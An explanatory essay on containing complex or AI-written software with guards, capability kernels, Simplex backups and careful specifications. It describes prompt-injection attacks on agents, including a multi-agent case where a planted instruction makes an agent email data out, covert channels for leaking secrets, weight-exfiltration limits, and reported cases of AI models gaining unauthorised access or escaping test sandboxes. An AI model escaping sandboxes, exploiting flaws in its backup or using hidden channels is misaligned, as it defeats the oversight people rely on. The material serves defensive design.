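Even the running total is easy to get wrong. If the agent has spent $4,500 and two requests for $400 arrive at the same moment, a guard that checks both before recording either will approve both, because each appears to bring the total to only $4,900. The agent will then have spent $5,300. To prevent this, the guard must check and record each payment as a single step. It must also reject negative amounts, since a payment of minus $4,000 would make room for another $4,000 of spending. And it must count the payments of every agent that uses the account, or ten agents could spend $50,000 a day between them.

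The rule against fraud is different because a guard can't check it from the payment request alone. Two requests to pay a plumber $900 for invoice 417 can be identical even if the plumber mended a pipe in one case and somebody forged the invoice in the other. Any program that sees only the request must give the same answer to both, no matter how intelligent it is. The company can give the guard more information, for instance by requiring a digital signature from an employee who has seen the repair. The guard then enforces the rule "no payment without a signature", and the company relies on the employee to check that the repair was done.

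### Limits on quantity

Some of the most useful limits ignore content completely. AI companies worry about theft of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space. If they fill one terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes, and only one gigabyte a day can leave the building, the theft takes:

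1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 days

The guard only counts bytes, so encrypting the weights or disguising them as photographs doesn't help the thief. If staff notice the unusual traffic after ten days, the thief has 1% of the model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes outbound limits of this kind around the computers that hold its model weights. The company called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. It expected to lower the limits eventually until even an attacker who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, so they were presumably not that low yet. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that the limits made moving "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. As a side benefit, introducing the limits required staff to find out how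 data was leaving the company's systems.

The theft in the example could take fewer than 1,000 days. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it takes 250 days. If there are ten ways out, each with its own limit, it takes 100. The limit gives small secrets almost no protection. One gigabyte a day is about 11,600 bytes a second, so a 32-byte encryption key could leave in three thousandths of a second.

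The same reasoning applies to physical actions. The dispenser could cap the amount of morphine it releases to a ward each hour, without evaluating individual orders. That would limit theft and runaway errors, but a single wrong dose can kill a patient, so the dispenser would still need its dose-limit check.

### Guards built for AI agents

Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the material and the agent follows them. Developers can train a model to resist such instructions but can't be sure it always will. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts a guard around the model instead.

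Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions one at a time:

1. The first model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. The second model reads the notes and summarises them. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
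3. The interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before every use of a tool.

The second model may be fooled by a sentence in the notes such as "forward this to the following address", but it can't add a step to the program. An attacker might instead try to change a detail the program uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient or file name. The interpreter records that the new address came from an untrusted document, so a rule can block the message.

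To rely on CaMeL's protection, people have to understand its interpreter and rules, which is far easier than understanding either model. CaMeL protects only against outsiders, though. If the first model misunderstands the user and writes a bad program, the interpreter will run it as long as it breaks no rule.

On AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with planted attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. The drop can be larger in more complicated systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in which one agent delegates to the others. On a set of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One reason is that the first model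 has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to supply descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

They also adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, CaMeL cut the attackers' success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 36.1% and 24.6% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. For a model like that, CaMeL had a clear downside and no measurable benefit in this test, so the case for using it depends on attacks that the test didn't include. That case is a good one, since Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large trial.

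CaMeL's interpreter needs rules to enforce, and people need to be able to read them. Amazon's Cedar is a small language for writing such rules. The company in the payments example could write:

`permit(principal == Agent::"bills", action == Action::"pay", resource) when { context.amount <= 1000 && resource.approved };`

This lets the agent called "bills" pay up to $1,000 to an approved recipient. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so another component would have to supply the day's total, and that component would become part of the guard.

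Amazon's engineers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has properties such as these two. Customers use a separate, faster version written in Rust. The engineers run both versions on large numbers of random requests and look for differences. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that writing the proofs exposed four bugs and that random testing helped find 21 more. The proofs apply only to the model, so confidence in the Rust code depends partly on the tests. Even if Cedar is correct, a company's rules can be wrong, for example because somebody typed 10000 instead of 1000.

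A guard like this doesn't have to slow an agent down much. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a prototype that refuses every action an agent hasn't been given permission for and records the others in a log designed to reveal tampering. An agent can pass permissions to another agent, but never more than it has itself. The prototype processed the typical action in less than 1.3 milliseconds, far less time than a language model takes to decide what to do. Zhang's term for the prototype, "verified kernel", is too generous, because computer-checked verification is still future work. The prototype also doesn't protect against someone who controls the computer's operating system.

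A guard can also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into types, which looks for attempts to escape from a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can recognise tricks that no written rule covers. But nobody can analyse it completely, so it fails Anderson's third condition and works best alongside fixed rules. Anthropic modified the version it uses during training to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

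### Barriers between components

A guard is useless if the agent can bypass it, and on most computers the operating system prevents this. Mainstream operating systems have millions of lines of code, and AI has made it much easier to find the flaws in them. seL4 is an attempt to make the essential part of an operating system small enough to prove correct. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the code needed to share a computer safely between programs. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

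seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object, such as an area of memory or a channel to another program, and states what its holder may do with it. The kernel keeps the tokens where programs can't forge them. If the dispenser's optimiser has no capability for the motor, it has no way to send the motor a command.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof of seL4 in 2009. The sizes they gave were approximately these:

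| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Kernel code in C | 8,700 |
| Kernel code in assembly language | 600 |
| Specification | 4,900 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

At 125 lines an hour, one person could read the C code in about 70 hours. The proof is more than twenty times as long, but a computer checks it, so nobody has to read it. The specification is over half as long as the code, so reading it instead reduces the amount of text by less than half. The greater benefit came later, when researchers used the specification to prove short statements about the whole kernel, such as that a program can't change data without a capability that allows it.

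The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time to develop new tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the hardware all worked correctly. Researchers have since extended it to the compiled program for some processors, so people using those processors no longer need to trust the compiler. The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also doesn't show that developers have assigned capabilities sensibly. If a developer mistakenly gives the optimiser a capability for the motor, a correct kernel will let the optimiser open drawers.

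On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The outside company running the tests had accidentally left its environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they had no internet access. The models didn't have to break out of the environment, and Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on that one layer of defence. Its report also mentions a case in which OpenAI's models did break out of a sealed environment, using a previously unknown flaw.

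A verified kernel could help prevent the second kind of failure but not the first. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. It also wants them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second barrier. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has made an exception.

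### The helicopter test

The best-known trial of isolation comes from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that applied formal verification to vehicles. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. When the programme began, a team of professional hackers could take over the helicopter's computers fairly easily.

The engineers used seL4 to divide the software on one of the helicopter's computers into compartments, and left some of the older, unverified software running inside them. The camera's compartment, for example, ran Linux. The engineers verified or rebuilt only some of the most important components, and controlled which compartments could communicate.

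In the summer of 2015, the hackers returned, and this time DARPA gave them control of the camera's compartment at the start, as though they had already broken into it. In six weeks they failed to get from there to the rest of the system, and they could not take over the helicopter's flight controls or disrupt its operation.

This is encouraging for anyone with a lot of unread code, because the camera's software was the same kind of code, and the engineers could protect the flight controls from it without making it trustworthy. By Anderson's standard, one team's six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that the system is secure. But the trial tested the whole arrangement, including the hardware and the connections between compartments, which the proof of seL4 assumes work correctly. The trial would be worth repeating with today's AI systems as the attackers.

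Isolation did not protect the camera. Someone who controlled it could have shown a false picture to the operators, who might then have steered the helicopter into a hill without any compartment breaking a rule. The dispenser's screen poses the same danger, so people read all the code for its confirmation panel.

### Hidden channels

Two components can communicate even when every official channel between them is closed. In a 1973 paper on the confinement problem, Butler Lampson pointed out that one program could signal to another by varying how heavily it used the computer. Suppose one program knows a secret key, another can send data over the internet, and they share a processor. In each tenth of a second, the first program keeps the processor busy to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0. The second reads the bit by measuring how fast its own work runs. At ten bits a second, they can transfer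 a 256-bit key in about 26 seconds without sending any message that a guard could check.

Ordinary output can also carry hidden information. Suppose the dispenser's optimiser could still read patients' names and sent its schedules to an outside supplier. If it gave the time of each dose to the second, it could choose any of 60 values for the seconds without affecting anyone's treatment, and each choice would carry nearly six bits. With 2,000 doses a day, it could send almost 1,500 bytes, enough for the names and diagnoses of several dozen patients.

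The developers could close most of this channel by rounding the times to the nearest five minutes. They could close the channel through the processor by running the two programs on separate computers. Narrowing such channels is generally easier than showing that none are left. It is therefore safer to withhold a secret from a component, as the dispenser's developers did with patients' names, than to let the component read it and try to control what it sends.

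Hidden channels matter mainly when software is designed to leak information. A careless AI is unlikely to create one and also supply a program to read it. An attacker might, and so might an AI system trying to get around its restrictions.

### Flaws in the hardware

Anderson assumed that the hardware worked properly, and noted that hardware faults had caused security problems in only a few isolated incidents. That assumption looks much weaker now. In 2018, researchers revealed two groups of flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in most of the processors then in use. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing its own access to the cache, a program could work out the contents of memory it had no permission to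 read.

Reading the operating system's code would not have revealed this, because the code was correct and the processor didn't behave as its description implied. A proof based on that description would miss it too. Manufacturers and software developers have since reduced the problem, partly through changes that make computers slower, but researchers continue to find related flaws. If a barrier is especially important, a team can put the components on separate machines, so that an attacker has to get through a network connection instead of a shared processor. That costs more, but the dispenser could easily have one small computer for the motor and the dose-limit check and another for everything else.

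### Permitted actions on someone else's behalf

A guard can also work correctly and still allow an action for the wrong person. Norm Hardy described the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use its compiler, which had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

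The compiler was using its own permissions to carry out a customer's request. Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. If customers must hand over a capability for the output file instead of just its name, they can only direct the compiler to files they could have written to themselves.

AI agents are especially prone to this problem because they hold many permissions and take instructions in ordinary language. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read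 the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

Each agent had kept outside data away from its own plan, but this protection failed because the data became an instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. The third agent had permission to send emails. The researchers prove that this can happen in any such team of two or more agents if one of them uses untrusted data and the agents can use one result in the next request.

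The solution is to send requests in two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. With this change, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded. The change lowered the success rate on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

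Outsiders can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. Suppose the company's bill-paying agent has the plan "if the invoice is marked overdue, pay it today; otherwise, wait for the monthly review". A supplier who has done a little work for the company, and is therefore an approved recipient, can send a $900 invoice marked overdue. The agent follows its plan, and the guard allows the payment because both the payment and the recipient are permitted. If the supplier does this repeatedly, the daily limit keeps the loss to $5,000 a day until a person looks at the invoices.

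## Simple backups that take over from complex software

A backup is a simple component that takes over when a complex one is about to cause harm. For example, if a self-driving car is heading for a wall, a guard that refuses every command from the car's AI won't stop the car, so a backup has to apply the brakes. People who understand the backup and the switch that activates it can limit the damage from a controller that nobody has read.

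### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A later paper by Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one:

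1. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine. It can move items around the list only through a small verified component, which stops it from adding, deleting or changing any.
2. When the fast program finishes, the verified component goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the items.

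The system always returns a correct answer, whether a person or an AI wrote the fast program. In the medicine dispenser, a short program that lists doses in the order they fall due could take over whenever the optimiser's schedule fails its check or takes more than eight seconds to produce.

Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover after a moving machine carries out a command, because people may be unable to check whether the command is the right one. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command and the switch predicts the resulting state. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

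Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software that was new with that aircraft. A second controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older methods can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, so both must be isolated from that software. The backup must also run on time and work despite every fault the designers have planned for.

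### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The backup can only brake, which slows the car by 5 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

But the switch can't wait until the car is 40 metres away. It checks the car only every half second, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate, by up to 2 metres a second every second. In half a second the car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres a second. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop. At 20 metres a second, the switch must therefore bring in the backup at any distance below:

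10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres

If the designers had set the limit at 40 metres, the car could pass a check when it was just over 40 metres from the wall, accelerate until the next check, and hit the wall at about 12 metres a second even though its brakes were working. Checking every tenth of a second would allow a limit of 42.8 metres.

A person could read this switch in a minute and still miss its main weakness, which is that it assumes a fixed braking rate. If ice cuts that rate from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 54.35 metres hits the wall at 13.5 metres per second. People have to know about the road as well as the code to understand the backup.

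### The aviation standard

Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM sets out a version for drones in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its "complex function" can be anything that hasn't gone through normal aviation checks, including machine learning. Four other components surround it: one that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Developers must build these four to the integrity level set by a safety assessment.

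The standard uses an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit at which the recovery function takes over. In the braking example, the wall is the outer limit and 54.35 metres is the inner one. Designers have to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They may use the system only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM also tells designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not to use a backup as an excuse for a badly designed complex function.

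The current version of F3269 is meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would suit AI-written code well, because the AI could rewrite the controller every week while people still understood the same backup. F3269 is also more permissive than the rules for airliners, which usually require source-code review for even the less critical of two components. Manufacturers can propose this method, but a regulator still has to accept it.

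### Backups for AI controllers

Researchers have built such backups for neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) had a small network balance a rod upright on a rotating arm. The network ran in one virtual machine, and the simple controller and safety monitor ran in another. The monitor calculated a number from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm. The number was 0 when the rod was upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. At 1 the simple controller took over, and it kept control until the number fell below 0.1, to prevent rapid switching. In one trial, the network began to lose control after the researchers gave the rod a hard push, and the simple controller steadied it.

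Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked the current state but didn't predict the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have carried the rod from a safe state to an unrecoverable one. They accepted this risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is reasonable for a pendulum, but the braking example shows why it would be dangerous in a car.

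*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for cars in which a backup looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method, and brakes if the AI misses one. The researchers can state exactly how tall an obstacle must be, at a given distance, for the method to be certain to detect it. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

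An earlier version braked for anything in view, even a car parked in the next lane. The new version gets lane positions from the AI, brakes fully only for obstacles in its own lane, and only slows down for those in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the AI's obstacle detection fails, as long as its lane detection works. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car.

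They treat the two kinds of detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system, both come from one neural network processing the same scene, so glare or fog could make both fail at once. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold if both fail. The change makes the backup less of a nuisance, but it also gives the AI some influence over when the backup acts.

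Other researchers are extending the idea to groups of AI agents. *GURU* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which a rules engine switches from the agents to validated conventional programs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that groups are harder to protect because people must also consider how separate controllers affect one another. For example, two backups might each move traffic from a busy network link to the other's link, and overload both.

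### Ground-collision avoidance

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a backup for human pilots. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness or become disoriented and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it.

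The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figures but describes plans for 2020 as still to come, so the count may be out of date.

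These figures come from the manufacturer, and a comparison of crash rates would be stronger evidence than a list of saves. But some of the saves are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the system pulling up an aircraft whose trainee pilot had lost consciousness and could not have done so.

The manoeuvre is simple, but deciding when to perform it is not. Lockheed Martin's programme manager describes the software as a set of "complex collision avoidance and autonomous decision making algorithms". A team that wants a backup people can understand should therefore allow time to read the code that decides when the backup takes over, which may be harder to follow than the recovery itself.

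The system must also not take over when pilots are flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. An unnecessary takeover can be dangerous. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as its designers had specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

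### The interlocks missing from Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows what can happen when designers leave out a backup. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

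At a hospital in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The machine then fired a beam far stronger than the patient should have received.

After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20's software. Students there had been making unusual entries that blew the machine's fuses, but the hardware shut off the beam and nobody was hurt. The Therac-20's good record showed that its hardware interlocks worked, but was weak evidence that its software was safe. A team with a working backup can also mistake a good record for proof that its software is safe, so it should log and investigate every time the backup takes over, even if no harm results.

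### Why testing cannot replace a backup

Testing may not be enough to show that complex software can run safely without a backup. In its safety analysis of the Therac-25, the manufacturer put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It did not justify the figure, and no practical amount of testing could have justified it.

The usual target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby give one way to derive it. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If there are a hundred different ways to lose an aircraft, and none should happen in that time, each can happen only about once in a billion hours.

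In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would take over 340 years, and a significant change to the code could force the testers to start again.

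Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

After a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is therefore only one half. To justify more confidence, people need other evidence, such as a proof or a design simple enough to analyse completely.

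Testing works well for more modest claims about reliability. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen emergencies without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. But the test cases must match the mix in real use, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong response. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can credibly support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 emergencies.

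### Combining two uncertain parts

Two programs that each fail once in a thousand emergencies will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more than independent failures would have produced. AI models share errors too, even when they come from different companies.

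One reason is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of emergencies, and each fails once in a hundred on the other 10%. Each then fails once in a thousand overall. But both fail together in:

10% × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 emergencies

That is ten times as often as simple multiplication suggests.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities safely when one of the two parts is very simple. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly call it faultless. The second uses fixed wiring and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

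Call the complex part A and the simple part B. People estimate how often A fails, but for B they estimate the chance that it has any dangerous flaw. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both parts fail in the same emergency.
2. If B has no flaw, it never fails, so danger requires both a failure of A and a flaw in B.
3. To be cautious, assume that a flawed B fails every time A does.
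4. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't change from one emergency to the next, so it doesn't affect the chance that A fails in this one.

Step 4 allows the multiplication:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is flawed)

If a complex program fails once in a thousand emergencies and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its simple backup is flawed, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't work for two complex programs, because both have flaws, and those flaws may show up in the same hard cases.

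The people making the estimates might also be wrong about both parts for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a 1 in 100,000 chance that both parts are certain to fail, which doubles the limit to about 1 in 50,000. If a team improved each part's figure to 1 in 10,000, the product would be 1 in 100 million, but the limit would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of the shared doubt. At that point the team would gain more from checking its requirements than from improving either part.

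The figure of 1 in 100 is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of making such judgements. They consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, depending on how thoroughly people have analysed the simple part.

### When the complex part finds the backup's flaws

Step 4 fails if the complex part can search for flaws in the backup. A reactor's software fails in whatever emergencies happen to occur, but an AI driver could create an emergency by learning which obstacles the laser scanner misses and steering toward one. If the backup has a flaw, the chance that the AI causes harm can then approach one, so the overall chance of harm is limited only by the chance that the backup is flawed.

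| Complex part | Chance that the simple part is flawed | Limit per 100,000 emergencies | Limit with shared doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Fails once in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | About 1 |
| Finds and uses any flaw | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | About 1,001 |
| Finds and uses any flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | About 11 |

The 1,000 in the third row is an average over many possible systems. In any one system the backup either has a flaw or doesn't, and an AI that finds one could use it in every emergency. The testing that showed the AI to be reliable no longer helps, and people can rely only on their confidence in the simple part.

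Suppose developers train an AI driver with the backup active, reward it for quick journeys and penalise it whenever the backup brakes. If the switch that triggers the backup wrongly classifies some unsafe driving as safe, training may favour that driving, even without malice.

A team that expects this kind of search should put most of its effort into the backup, including a formal proof if possible. The team can also limit the number of attempts by leaving the simple controller in charge after each takeover until a person has found the cause. But that won't help if the AI can practise on a copy of the backup, or if its first successful attempt does the damage.

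### Tasks with no safe state

Cars can usually stop and reactors can shut down, so their backups can bring them to a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the Boeing 777's second controller has to be able to fly it. A backup that must keep the system running is larger than one that only brakes, so people have more to read.

In medicine, the safe state can depend on the drug. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. A backup can stop the pump, which leaves the patient in pain but safe from an overdose. If a pump delivers a drug that keeps the patient's heart working, stopping it could be fatal.

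ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, and a hospital could similarly keep a locked cupboard for times when the dispenser rejects an order. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, July 2026) reports test flights of F-16s that AI can fly, with a human supervising. But people need time to react. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the MCAS failure, and the car in the braking example would travel 200 metres in that time. The switch would have to act much earlier, and the person would have to keep practising a job the AI normally does.

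A backup can't undo some actions, such as an AI agent emailing a patient's records to a stranger. The switch that hands control to the backup has to act before the email is sent, so it is a guard and has the same limits as other guards.

For other tasks, no simple component can do the work. If an AI that reads chest X-rays becomes unreliable, a short program can't read them instead. The hospital can hold the images until a doctor is free, but this is safe only for patients who can wait. Changes to large computer systems raise a similar problem. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that enforces a fixed approval procedure before an AI agent can change a cloud system. The gate can reliably block unapproved changes, but it can't guarantee that an approved change makes sense.

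## Writing the specification and controlling changes to the core

Checkers, guards and backups enforce written rules, and they can't make up for anything those rules leave out. The specification therefore needs at least as much care as the code that enforces it, and every later change to either needs the same care.

### When a specification is quicker to read

Reading a specification instead of code saves effort only if the specification is much shorter. For the dispenser's motor control it is, at 600 lines against 12,000. For seL4 it was over half as long as the code. For small programs it can be longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, discuss a task called `sort_third`, which sorts every third item of a list and leaves the others where they are. Python needs three lines for this:

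`l = list(l)`
`l[::3] = sorted(l[::3])`
`return l`

The formal specification takes 14 lines, and most programmers would find the Python easier.

A specification saves the most reading when fast code is complicated but a slow version is simple. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that an inefficient program can serve as the specification if it is obviously correct. In an example from *Lean* (2026), his slides for a talk in March, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, a branching data structure. He then asked an AI for a version that would not run out of memory on very deep trees, with a proof that both versions always give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof, but a reader needs to understand only the original three. Amazon's Cedar works similarly on a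 larger scale, with a Lean model about a tenth the size of the Rust code, according to de Moura's slides for a talk in May.

The specification must also be stable. People have to reread whatever changes, so a specification half as long as the code saves no reading if it changes twice as often. A rule like "No dose above the patient's limit" may stay the same for years while programmers rewrite the code that implements it, whereas a full description of the dispenser's menus would change with every new menu.

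### Specifying a sorting function

Even a short, stable specification is useless if it leaves out too much, and gaps are easy to miss. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts numbers and writes the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The table uses the input 3, 1, 3, 2 to show the effect of adding requirements.

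| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty list) |
| It has as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in the output is also in the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input is also in the output | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Each value appears as often as it did in the input | None |

The last requirement means that the same items come back, which makes the three before it unnecessary. Together with "in order", it leaves only the right answer: 1, 2, 3, 3. The specification of `sort_third` needs the same requirement. Without it, a program could replace every third item with zero and still meet the specification.

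Even this specification may not be enough for a real system. If the dispenser sorts orders by time and two are due at 9:00, the specification allows either to come first. A ward that wants the earlier request served first has to add that rule. The specification also sets no time limit, so a program could meet it and still be too slow to use.

### Faults at the edges of verified software

Several teams have searched for faults in software that came with proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. They looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

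Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk. One system, Verdi, treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request and crashed when only part had arrived. A client could also hide a second command inside a request, which made Verdi give wrong answers to later requests.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. The build tool for another system, IronFleet, stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. If a later message reported that the prover had crashed, the tool missed it and accepted the program, even if the program contained a false claim. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

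The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests, so a network fault could not make it carry out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover duplicates and did not consider this a bug. The researchers thought most applications would expect the protection. A proof can't settle that disagreement, which is about what users need.

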